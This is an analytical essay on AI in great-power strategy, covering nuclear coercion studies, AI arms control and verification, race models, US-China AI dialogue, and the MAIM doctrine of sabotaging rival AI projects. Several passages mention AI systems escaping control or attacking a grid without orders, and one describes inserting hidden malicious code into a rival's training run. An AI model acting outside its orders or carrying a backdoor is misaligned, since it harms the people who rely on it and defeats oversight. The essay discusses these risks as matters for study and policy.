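Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without them. After accounting for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that such threats work best when a state can seize what it is demanding or carry out its threat with little harm to itself. A nuclear weapon is no use for seizing a province intact, and using one would have severe consequences for the state that did so.

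Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable view of nuclear strength in the same journal issue. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 observations, one for each state facing each opponent. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals 54% of the time, and the state with fewer did so 15% of the time. Kroenig argues that the stronger side will run a greater risk of nuclear war before backing down because it expects to suffer less in one.

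The studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare different groups of states and define success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and many of the targets in their data had none. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and only where both sides have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target does what the threatening state demanded, without much fighting. In Kroenig's data, a state can succeed by keeping what it already had, which is closer to deterrence. Both findings could be true if nuclear superiority helps a state keep what it has but rarely helps it gain anything more.

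Kroenig's evidence is more limited because his 52 observations come from 20 crises and are not independent, since one side's win is usually the other side's loss. Both studies also miss cases in which a weaker state gave way before anyone made a threat, so they may understate how much states gain from having strong weapons.

Some of this applies to AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions suggest that an AI cyberattack would be a more believable threat than a nuclear strike, because a state can keep it small and carry it out without doing itself much harm. But it is no better at seizing territory, and the target may find such a small attack easy to endure. Kroenig's mechanism requires both sides to know who is ahead. Rivals could roughly count each other's warheads, but they have no comparable count for AI, and CNAS warns that even the arrival of AGI might not be observable. Two rivals could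 each think they were stronger, and Fearon argues that this kind of disagreement can make bargaining fail.

A nuclear threat also keeps its force longer than a threat based on a software flaw, because the target can fix the flaw once threatened but can't protect its cities from a warhead. If the rival has nuclear weapons of its own, they limit what a state can extract from it with even a very capable AI. Fearon, in a chapter of the same collection as Mueller's, argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test such a complex operation in advance and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from any network. Even a state with a huge lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

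### Trading restraint for restraint

A state that can't frighten a rival into a concession may be able to get one by offering restraint in return. The usual precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In 1969 the US Senate had approved Safeguard, a missile defence system, on the Vice President's casting vote. One argument for it was that American negotiators would then have something to trade. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to have no more than two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

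Three features of missile defence made the trade possible. Each side feared what the other might build, both were giving up the same kind of thing, and each could check on the other with its own satellites, since the radars were enormous and took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, long before it could have changed the military balance. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

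A bargaining chip is useful only if its owner is willing to trade it. The United States did not trade away its lead in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviets built their own, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the arms talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. A state with a four-month lead in AI has less time to make a similar decision.

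The 1972 treaty is also a poor precedent for AI because it restricted building interceptors, and a state can't fire interceptors it hasn't built. The owner of a powerful AI that already does a country's accounts is unlikely to delete it. The owner can offer not to use it in attacks, but the rival then needs a way to check how the owner uses the same AI.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

In the collection's final chapter, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They base this on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces.

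If the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, as warships and cargo ships do, a rival can check compliance from a distance, without intrusive inspection. Nuclear technology is harder to judge from outside, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology is a small part of the economy, so inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and learn almost nothing about the rest of the country's military or economy. Governments have therefore been willing to let them in.

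Inspectors checking an arms control agreement can't tell a military AI model from a civilian one without examining its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Because the same systems are used throughout the economy and the armed forces, that examination would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Any inspection strict enough to catch cheating would therefore reveal more than the owner could accept, even when both governments sincerely want a deal.

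Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, instead of trying to control AI itself. The cartel could, for example, require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a watermark that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and to avoid exclusion from rich markets. The proposal seems better suited to drones and other weapons that a rival can capture or observe than to the flaw-finder. A state could cheat by running an unmarked copy of the AI on ordinary computers, and the marks on its other systems wouldn't reveal that copy.

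### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals may not agree to mutual restraint even when inspection is possible, because each may do better by racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows when this happens. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither betrayed the other.

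In the study's model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which represents misuse, an uncontrolled AI or a great-power crisis.

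The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two sizes of the shared cost.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 26 |
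| *c* = 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| *c* = 30 | Baseline | 60 | 6 |
| *c* = 30 | Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60. With a cost of 30, a country does better by going slowly if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still accelerate if it expects its rival to. In that case the damage will happen anyway, and accelerating gives it an even chance at the prize. Fear of disaster makes a deal possible, but each side still needs a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

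Abraham and her co-authors also consider a race with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. A country can then punish cheating by racing in every later round. Suppose that *c* is only 10 and that, in each round without AGI, a country earns 3 if both go slowly, 2 if both race and 5 if it races alone. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, cooperating is worth 87 and cheating about 73, so the deal holds. If the chance is 50%, cooperating is worth 63 and cheating 65.5, so the deal collapses. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange while AGI still looks distant, although governments feel the least need for it then.

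The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks, and that coming second has no advantages of its own. Nobody knows the value of *c*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that *c* must be large for anyone who takes the race seriously, since an AI powerful enough to bring decisive military advantage could also provoke a war or escape control. They therefore see the race as a problem of trust, as in the lower half of the table. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. In his basic model for RAND, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though he finds that large enough shared dangers could make cooperation possible.

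### The case against a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that the United States shouldn't try to make a deal at all. They give several reasons:

- American courts and companies would obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side didn't. They cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record in the Cold War.
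- China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so a rule that slows everyone down helps China.
- Verification is close to impossible, because a model's harmless and harmful uses look the same to an inspector.
- Sharing technology in exchange for promises can spread the weapon. Some of the knowledge that the United States gave out under its Atoms for Peace programme ended up in other countries' nuclear weapons programmes.

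They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible. According to a note at the end, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, which contains the argument about verification. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Vaynman and Volpe independently reach much the same diagnosis.

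Dodge and Hochberg's claim about cheating is weaker than it looks, because the Soviets cheated on the 1972 treaty and it still kept both sides' missile defences small for three decades. Cheating matters if the cheat can gain enough before the other side notices, and for AI that may depend on how large a secret project would have to be. A rival could look for huge data centres if dangerous capabilities require them, but if a copied model on a few racks of computers is enough, Dodge and Hochberg are probably right.

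They say that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, but their alternative, export controls, also depends on knowing where the chips go. They describe how badly this tracking works at present. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls have the advantage of not requiring China's agreement. But by Dodge and Hochberg's account they would gain the United States five to ten years at best, and after that it would face an equal with no agreement in place.

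Their strongest point is that American restraint may gain nothing if Beijing thinks the danger is small, or expects to catch up while Washington waits. In the one-round version of the RAND model, a deal holds only if both countries think the shared danger outweighs the gain from racing. Over many rounds, a deal can hold even when they don't think so, but it becomes harder to sustain as the danger looks smaller. CNAS recommends preparing for either outcome by keeping American technology out of China's AI programme while opening diplomatic channels with China about AI.

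### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides announced a standing dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The standing dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts. They match closely, except that the White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text does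 not.

Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general statement from Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

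VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Trump also rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology during the trip. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

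The incident channel is the more useful of the two results so far. If an AI breaks into a rival's grid without orders, a quick and believable message might keep the rival from treating the accident as an attack, and neither side loses any military advantage by using the channel. If both sides kept the pledge on human involvement, it would rule out the automatic retaliation that Mueller mentions. But neither government has publicly defined a "major" action, and an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just clicked to approve it. Neither side has yet given up a capability in exchange for the other doing the same.

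## Could building the weapon provoke the attack it is meant to prevent?

Building a powerful AI can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Even when both governments know all the facts, a rival has a reason to fight before the AI is ready, because the builder can't credibly promise not to use its new power later. This is known as a commitment problem, and Powell's 2006 article traces such wars to large, rapid shifts in power.

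Suppose Strongland and Weakville are dividing a province that will yield 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would permanently settle who owns it and cost each side 10. Each side would have a 50% chance of winning this year, but next year Strongland will have an AI that raises its chance to 90%, and both governments know it.

If Weakville fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. If it waits, Strongland could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war next year and won't settle for less, which leaves Weakville at most 100 for the last nine years. Even if Strongland hands over all of this year's income, another 100, as compensation, waiting is worth at most 200 to Weakville, so it attacks. Both countries would have done better to split the income evenly for ten years, which is worth 500 to each, but Strongland can't credibly promise today to do that.

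A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the AI raised Strongland's chance only to 55%, Weakville could hope for up to 415 over the last nine years, and most of this year's income would make up the difference.

### A test for the attacker

A rival deciding whether to attack an AI project needs five estimates:

- *d*, the chance that the AI gives its holder a decisive advantage
- *a*, the chance that the holder would exploit that advantage
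- *V*, what the rival loses if the holder does
- *r*, the chance that an attack stops the project
- *c*, the cost of attacking, including any retaliation

If the rival does nothing, it can expect to lose *daV*. If it attacks, it pays *c* and still faces that loss whenever the attack fails, which adds (1 − *r*)*daV*. Attacking is the better choice if

*r* × *d* × *a* × *V* > *c*

If *V* = 100, *c* = 20, *d* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 1, the left-hand side is 30, so the rival attacks. If *a* falls to 0.3, or *r* falls to 0.5, the left-hand side is 15 and the rival does not attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

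The state with the AI can try to change the result in several ways, which Mueller sorts into denial, punishment and positive inducements in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Denial means hiding and hardening AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to work, which lowers *r*. Punishment raises *c* by threatening retaliation, though a state can't retaliate against a saboteur it can't identify. Inducements such as openness or shared technology make peace more attractive, and openness may also lower *a*.

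All five numbers are the rival's own estimates. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a rival might attack to stop a disarming first strike that the AI could never have carried out.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on the threat of such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state alone develops it and controls it, every other state is at its mercy. If that state loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Rivals face a threat to their survival either way, so they will sabotage the project before it gets that far. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction,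 or MAIM.

They describe a ladder of sabotage that a rival could climb:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

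The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters the other by being able to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, the attack comes first and is meant to stop a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to something easier to verify.

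*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of the current situation, because states already have the motive and the means. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have remarkably poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better security would take time and money that a company would rather put into winning the race.

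This gives a state a reason not to seek a dominant AI openly, since it could lose the whole project if it did. It also gives the state a reason not to use the AI it already has in attacks. Frequent use would weaken the state's threats and could also raise a watching rival's estimate of *a* from 0.3 to 0.6, which would make the data centre training the next model worth attacking.

Supporters of MAIM want governments to make it safer by discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, and letting each other see more of their AI projects. Some of this conflicts with ordinary security advice. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who wants MAIM to work might not want laboratories to adopt the strictest cybersecurity, since a rival that can watch and hack a project has less need to bomb it.

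### Knowing when to attack

To estimate *d*, the rival has to know what the other side is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why this is hard. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American companies were spending, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying itself can raise tensions, because an agent sent to monitor a rival's progress looks much like one sent to steal its work.

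False alarms are a serious problem when real danger is rare. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are truly close to giving it dominance, and an intelligence service flags 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags 45 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is only 19%. With *a*, *V*, *r* and *c* as they were at the start, the left-hand side of the test is about 11 and the government holds back. If its leaders put *V* at 200 instead of 100, the figure is about 23 and they attack, even though the flagged project is probably harmless.

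Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race itself and say MAIM would push governments to be more open with each other. They are right that spies would misread AI projects even without a theory of deterrence. But a government that has publicly committed to sabotage will find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would help. In her chapter of the same collection, Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't judge each other's abilities or intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore favours moving quickly, provided rivals can follow progress through published tests and the amount of computing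 power in use. Her case depends on this openness, but she concedes that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage, in another chapter, thinks speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. A fast race in secret would combine the uncertainty that worries Kreps with the carelessness that worries Brundage.

Even a well-informed rival has to decide how much progress warrants an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an essay in which he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that MAIM has no obvious threshold for an attack. They warned that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

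Hendrycks and Khoja offer a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. One critic, David Abecassis, replied that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

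Everyone would notice an attack on a power grid, but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI so gradually that even its own managers might struggle to name the day the work became autonomous. Delaney notes that the leading state could exploit this by expanding its computing power in steps, each too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can use early, mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far. That works only if the leader notices the sabotage and understands the reason for it, and a secretly spoiled training run may look like an ordinary failure.

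### Would the rival expect to lose everything?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70%. China has reason to fear the runaway lead that the dominance doctrine predicts, and it probably watches American laboratories closely enough to see one coming. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China's nuclear weapons also lower *d*, for the reasons Fearon gives.

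A rival might also believe that the leader could dominate it but doubt that the leader would choose to, which lowers *a*. Delaney distinguishes being able to defeat any opponent from being able to do so while losing very little. Even a dominant United States might decide that subduing China would use up resources it could spend on growth, end profitable trade, and expose a few American cities to surviving warheads.

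Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no government can rely on this, and that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. The Strongland example shows how hard it is for a state to make such assurances believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would bind itself so firmly.

Assurances also don't reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose the rival puts *a* at 0.3, but thinks that if the holder doesn't exploit the AI, there is still a 30% chance that the holder loses control of it, with equally bad results. The chance of harm from either source is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Using this in place of *a* raises the left-hand side of the test to about 25, which is above 20, so the rival attacks. A rival could therefore attack even a state that has always shown restraint, because it doubts that the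 state's engineers can control the AI.

### Would sabotage work?

Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are exposed, security is weak and the chip supply is fragile. The two sides are partly discussing different goals, since destroying a country's entire AI industry would take an enormous attack but bribing one engineer might be enough to spoil a particular training run.

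Spoiling a training run only delays a rival's AI program, however, as Stuxnet delayed enrichment at Natanz. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. If the United States were four months ahead, a six-month delay would put China in front, giving the United States the stronger motive for sabotage. The mutual sabotage in Root's model seems a natural result.

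Sabotage can also make a finished AI less useful as a weapon. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or just claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to rely on the model in a war, and checking it could take a long time.

A state can lower *r* by moving its AI underground or spreading the training over many sites. Delaney lists this as a reason attacks might fail, but he also thinks the work would take enough time and money to give China a chance to catch up. The leading state would then protect its project but lose some of the lead that made it worth attacking.

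### The cost of trying

The strongest reason for a rival to hold back is probably *c*. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and missile strikes on American soil would put that at risk. Delaney notes that American officials apparently couldn't tell whether a Chinese missile headed for the United States carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one AI project could look like the start of a general war.

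Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a rival would start with attacks at the bottom of the ladder, which are cheap and which states already carry out, and that attitudes will change as governments see the stakes. They also reject the charge from Rehman and his colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. That argument might help a government justify an attack to its own citizens, but it doesn't lower *c* much, because the country under attack is unlikely to agree.

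Milder steps on the escalation ladder do reduce the cost. If hackers can spoil a training run without being caught, *c* might fall from 20 to 5, and then even a rival that puts *a* at 0.3 has reason to act. That secrecy also makes the target's threat to retaliate less useful. MAIM may therefore describe a world of frequent, covert sabotage better than one in which fear of missiles restrains everyone.

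### Would the threat stop anyone?

So far the test covers only the attacker's decision. For MAIM to deter, the leading state must also prefer stopping its project to having it sabotaged. Rehman and his colleagues doubt that it would, because giving up the project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, stopping is worth nothing, and sabotage has an 80% chance of success. Racing on then has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it is still better than stopping. But successful sabotage could also do further damage, such as wrecking power stations or starting a wider conflict. If that damage comes to 30, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4, and the leader does better by stopping.

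Hendrycks and Khoja's reply amounts to adding such deterrents. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection and would face steadily harsher attacks. By ignoring repeated warnings, it would also convince its rivals that it meant to dominate them. They don't think a state that expected all this would race anyway, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did, because the threats could push it towards safer methods and slow it down. This is a weaker claim than that no power would dare to try. Mazarr also points out a flaw in the timing, since a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes may be able to prevent it.

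The leading country might find it easier to stop if it got something in return. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to attack American laboratories would probably also accept limits on its own laboratories, and Washington would accept a joint slowdown much more readily than a surrender.

### How likely is an AI-driven war?

Delaney's other two claims are that China would carry out effective sabotage if it expected to lose its power, and that the United States would then back down. He gives each about 60%. Multiplying the three figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months.

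Delaney's numbers also imply a 42% chance that China mounts effective sabotage, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The second figure is the closest estimate here of the risk of war, though it is probably too high, since it would include a cyberattack followed only by verbal condemnation. Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent, but he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so the combined figure could be quite different. These numbers are one researcher's judgements and are not based on surveys or historical frequencies.

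Mazarr thinks a sudden bid for domination is unlikely, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps. He expects it to be strong in some fields and weak in others, and even its best results to take time to matter, since scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, the shift in power looks more like the 55% case in the Strongland example than the 90% one. He reports that officials and AI leaders in the United States assume they can stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts see a long contest in which defeat is not approaching. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, few of which would come from a great power.

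Brundage expects much faster change. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave governments much less time to adjust, though it wouldn't by itself make any country dominant.

Leaders' expectations may matter as much as which forecast is right. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Some options could help American AI but destabilise relations with China, and how seriously participants took them depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. An exercise is very different from a real crisis, but the participants' reasoning fits the test, because they were willing to run more risk the higher they put *d*.

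### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whichever country leads it, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The main parts of their strategy are to make the US AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not cripple it, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

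The first part lowers *r* for anyone thinking of attacking American AI. The second reduces the danger a Chinese lead would pose to the United States. That lowers *d* and *V* in Washington's calculation, giving it less reason to attack Chinese data centres. If Washington cut its estimate of *d* from 0.5 to 0.25, the original 30 would drop to 15.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. Resilience would include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, protecting power and water systems, and training people to cope when those systems fail. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, peace lasted because neither side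 could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to launch one.

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that secret, heavily protected projects would cause panic, because rivals could neither see inside them nor stop them. The construction period is also dangerous. If a rival thinks an attack would certainly work today but would have only a 40% chance next year, it has a reason to attack before the protection is finished, just as Weakville had a reason to fight before Strongland's AI was ready. A state could reduce this problem by first securing its hospitals, power grid and water supply, which would protect it against a rival's AI without hiding its own.

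## Can a state prove that it will not use the AI it holds?

A state probably can't prove that it will never use a powerful AI against its rivals, but it may be able to convince them that the danger is small enough to accept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it came to hold AI that made such a threat easy. They call this kind of threat "trampling". The promise is narrow, since the United States could keep it and still stop a rival's trains.

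They don't claim that this promise is the best policy, only that governments should weigh it against alternatives such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or not building superintelligence at all. They also doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival's fear of one could be enough to start a war. The United States would give up the ability to dominate its rivals in return for a lower risk of a very destructive war. It made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

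The government would make the promise, but private companies build the AI. Rivals may not care much about the difference. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

### A promise from a state that is getting stronger

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. One, which they call the power shift problem, is the commitment problem that Strongland faced, since the state would have to keep its promise when it is far stronger. Its good behaviour now, while other countries can still hurt it, is weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Penalties would also deter it less, because a fine that would cripple today's economy might be trivial to one that AI has made ten times larger.

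The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In game theory a state's "type" is what it privately wants, and in most models this never changes. In reality it can change, because elections replace leaders and leaders change their minds. A rival may also suspect that American officials will find dominance more attractive as it comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so no official's past conduct can show whether the suspicion is right.

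Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm, and the United States abusing a decisive advantage would do it 100. If the rival is sure that the United States will get that advantage, it will tolerate at most a 20% chance of abuse. Suppose also that today's government is entirely trustworthy, but each year there is a 5% chance that an aggressive one takes over. The chance that this has happened passes 20% in the fifth year, so a rival that expects the advantage to last longer than that would rather fight now.

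Threats have less of this difficulty, if any. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) compares signals of good intentions with signals of willingness to fight. As a state grows more powerful, its threats become more believable because it will be readier to fight later, but its friendly gestures become less believable because it may be behaving well only until it no longer has to. Friendly gestures often leave even an honest state more exposed to attack, so honest states hesitate to make them, and a dishonest state can then hold back too without standing out.

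Yoder also points out that the other side often can't tell why a state made a gesture. A state that keeps its AI out of a border dispute may respect its neighbour's independence, or may just not care about that border. With AI, the state may also be saving the best software flaws it has found for something bigger.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

The usual way to make such a promise believable is a costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's original two mechanisms, distinguishing them by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

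| Signal | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A president vows in public to respect other countries' sovereignty, and loses face by breaking the vow |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The state builds an expensive facility for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | The state pays every year to account for the AI chips in its data centres |
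| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | The state deposits assets abroad and recovers them if it keeps its promise |

CSET's examples include the testing facility and the chip accounting. Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, building an American nuclear base in an allied country is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes a later war less harmful to its owner.

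Quek also tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and had backed the threat with one of the signals. All four kinds made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits. But Quek tested threats, and the countries in his scenario weren't about to become unbeatable.

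### A game with two kinds of state

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to that harder case. A state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state chooses a signal, which the rival sees before deciding whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gets its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state and 0 to a restrained one. War is worth −20 to each side, and peace is worth 0. The rival would rather fight than let the state dominate it, so it attacks any state that doesn't signal, leaving that state with −20. The table shows what a state gets if it signals and the rival believes it.

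| What the state offers | Aggressive state promises, then dominates | Aggressive state keeps its promise | Restrained state keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 10 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Sunk cost of 110 | −10 | −110 | −110 |
| Penalty of 30 for breaking the promise | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 100 for breaking the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rival learns nothing from a sunk cost of 10, because the aggressive state would also pay it and still gain 90. A higher cost makes the problem worse. The restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20, but the aggressive state would pay up to 120, because it would gain both peace and dominance. At a cost of 110, only the aggressive state would still want to pay. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whatever it does with its AI.

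Kydd (2000) found that states can reassure each other when trustworthy states will take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. He applies this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to win trust at the end of the Cold War. A decisive advantage reverses this condition, because a state that plans to cheat then has more to gain from being trusted than a trustworthy state does.

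A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because only a state that cheats incurs it, but it has to be very large. A penalty of 30 still leaves the aggressive state a gain of 70, and only a penalty of at least 100 removes the temptation. A deposit works much the same way, except that in Patell and Guest's model the state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

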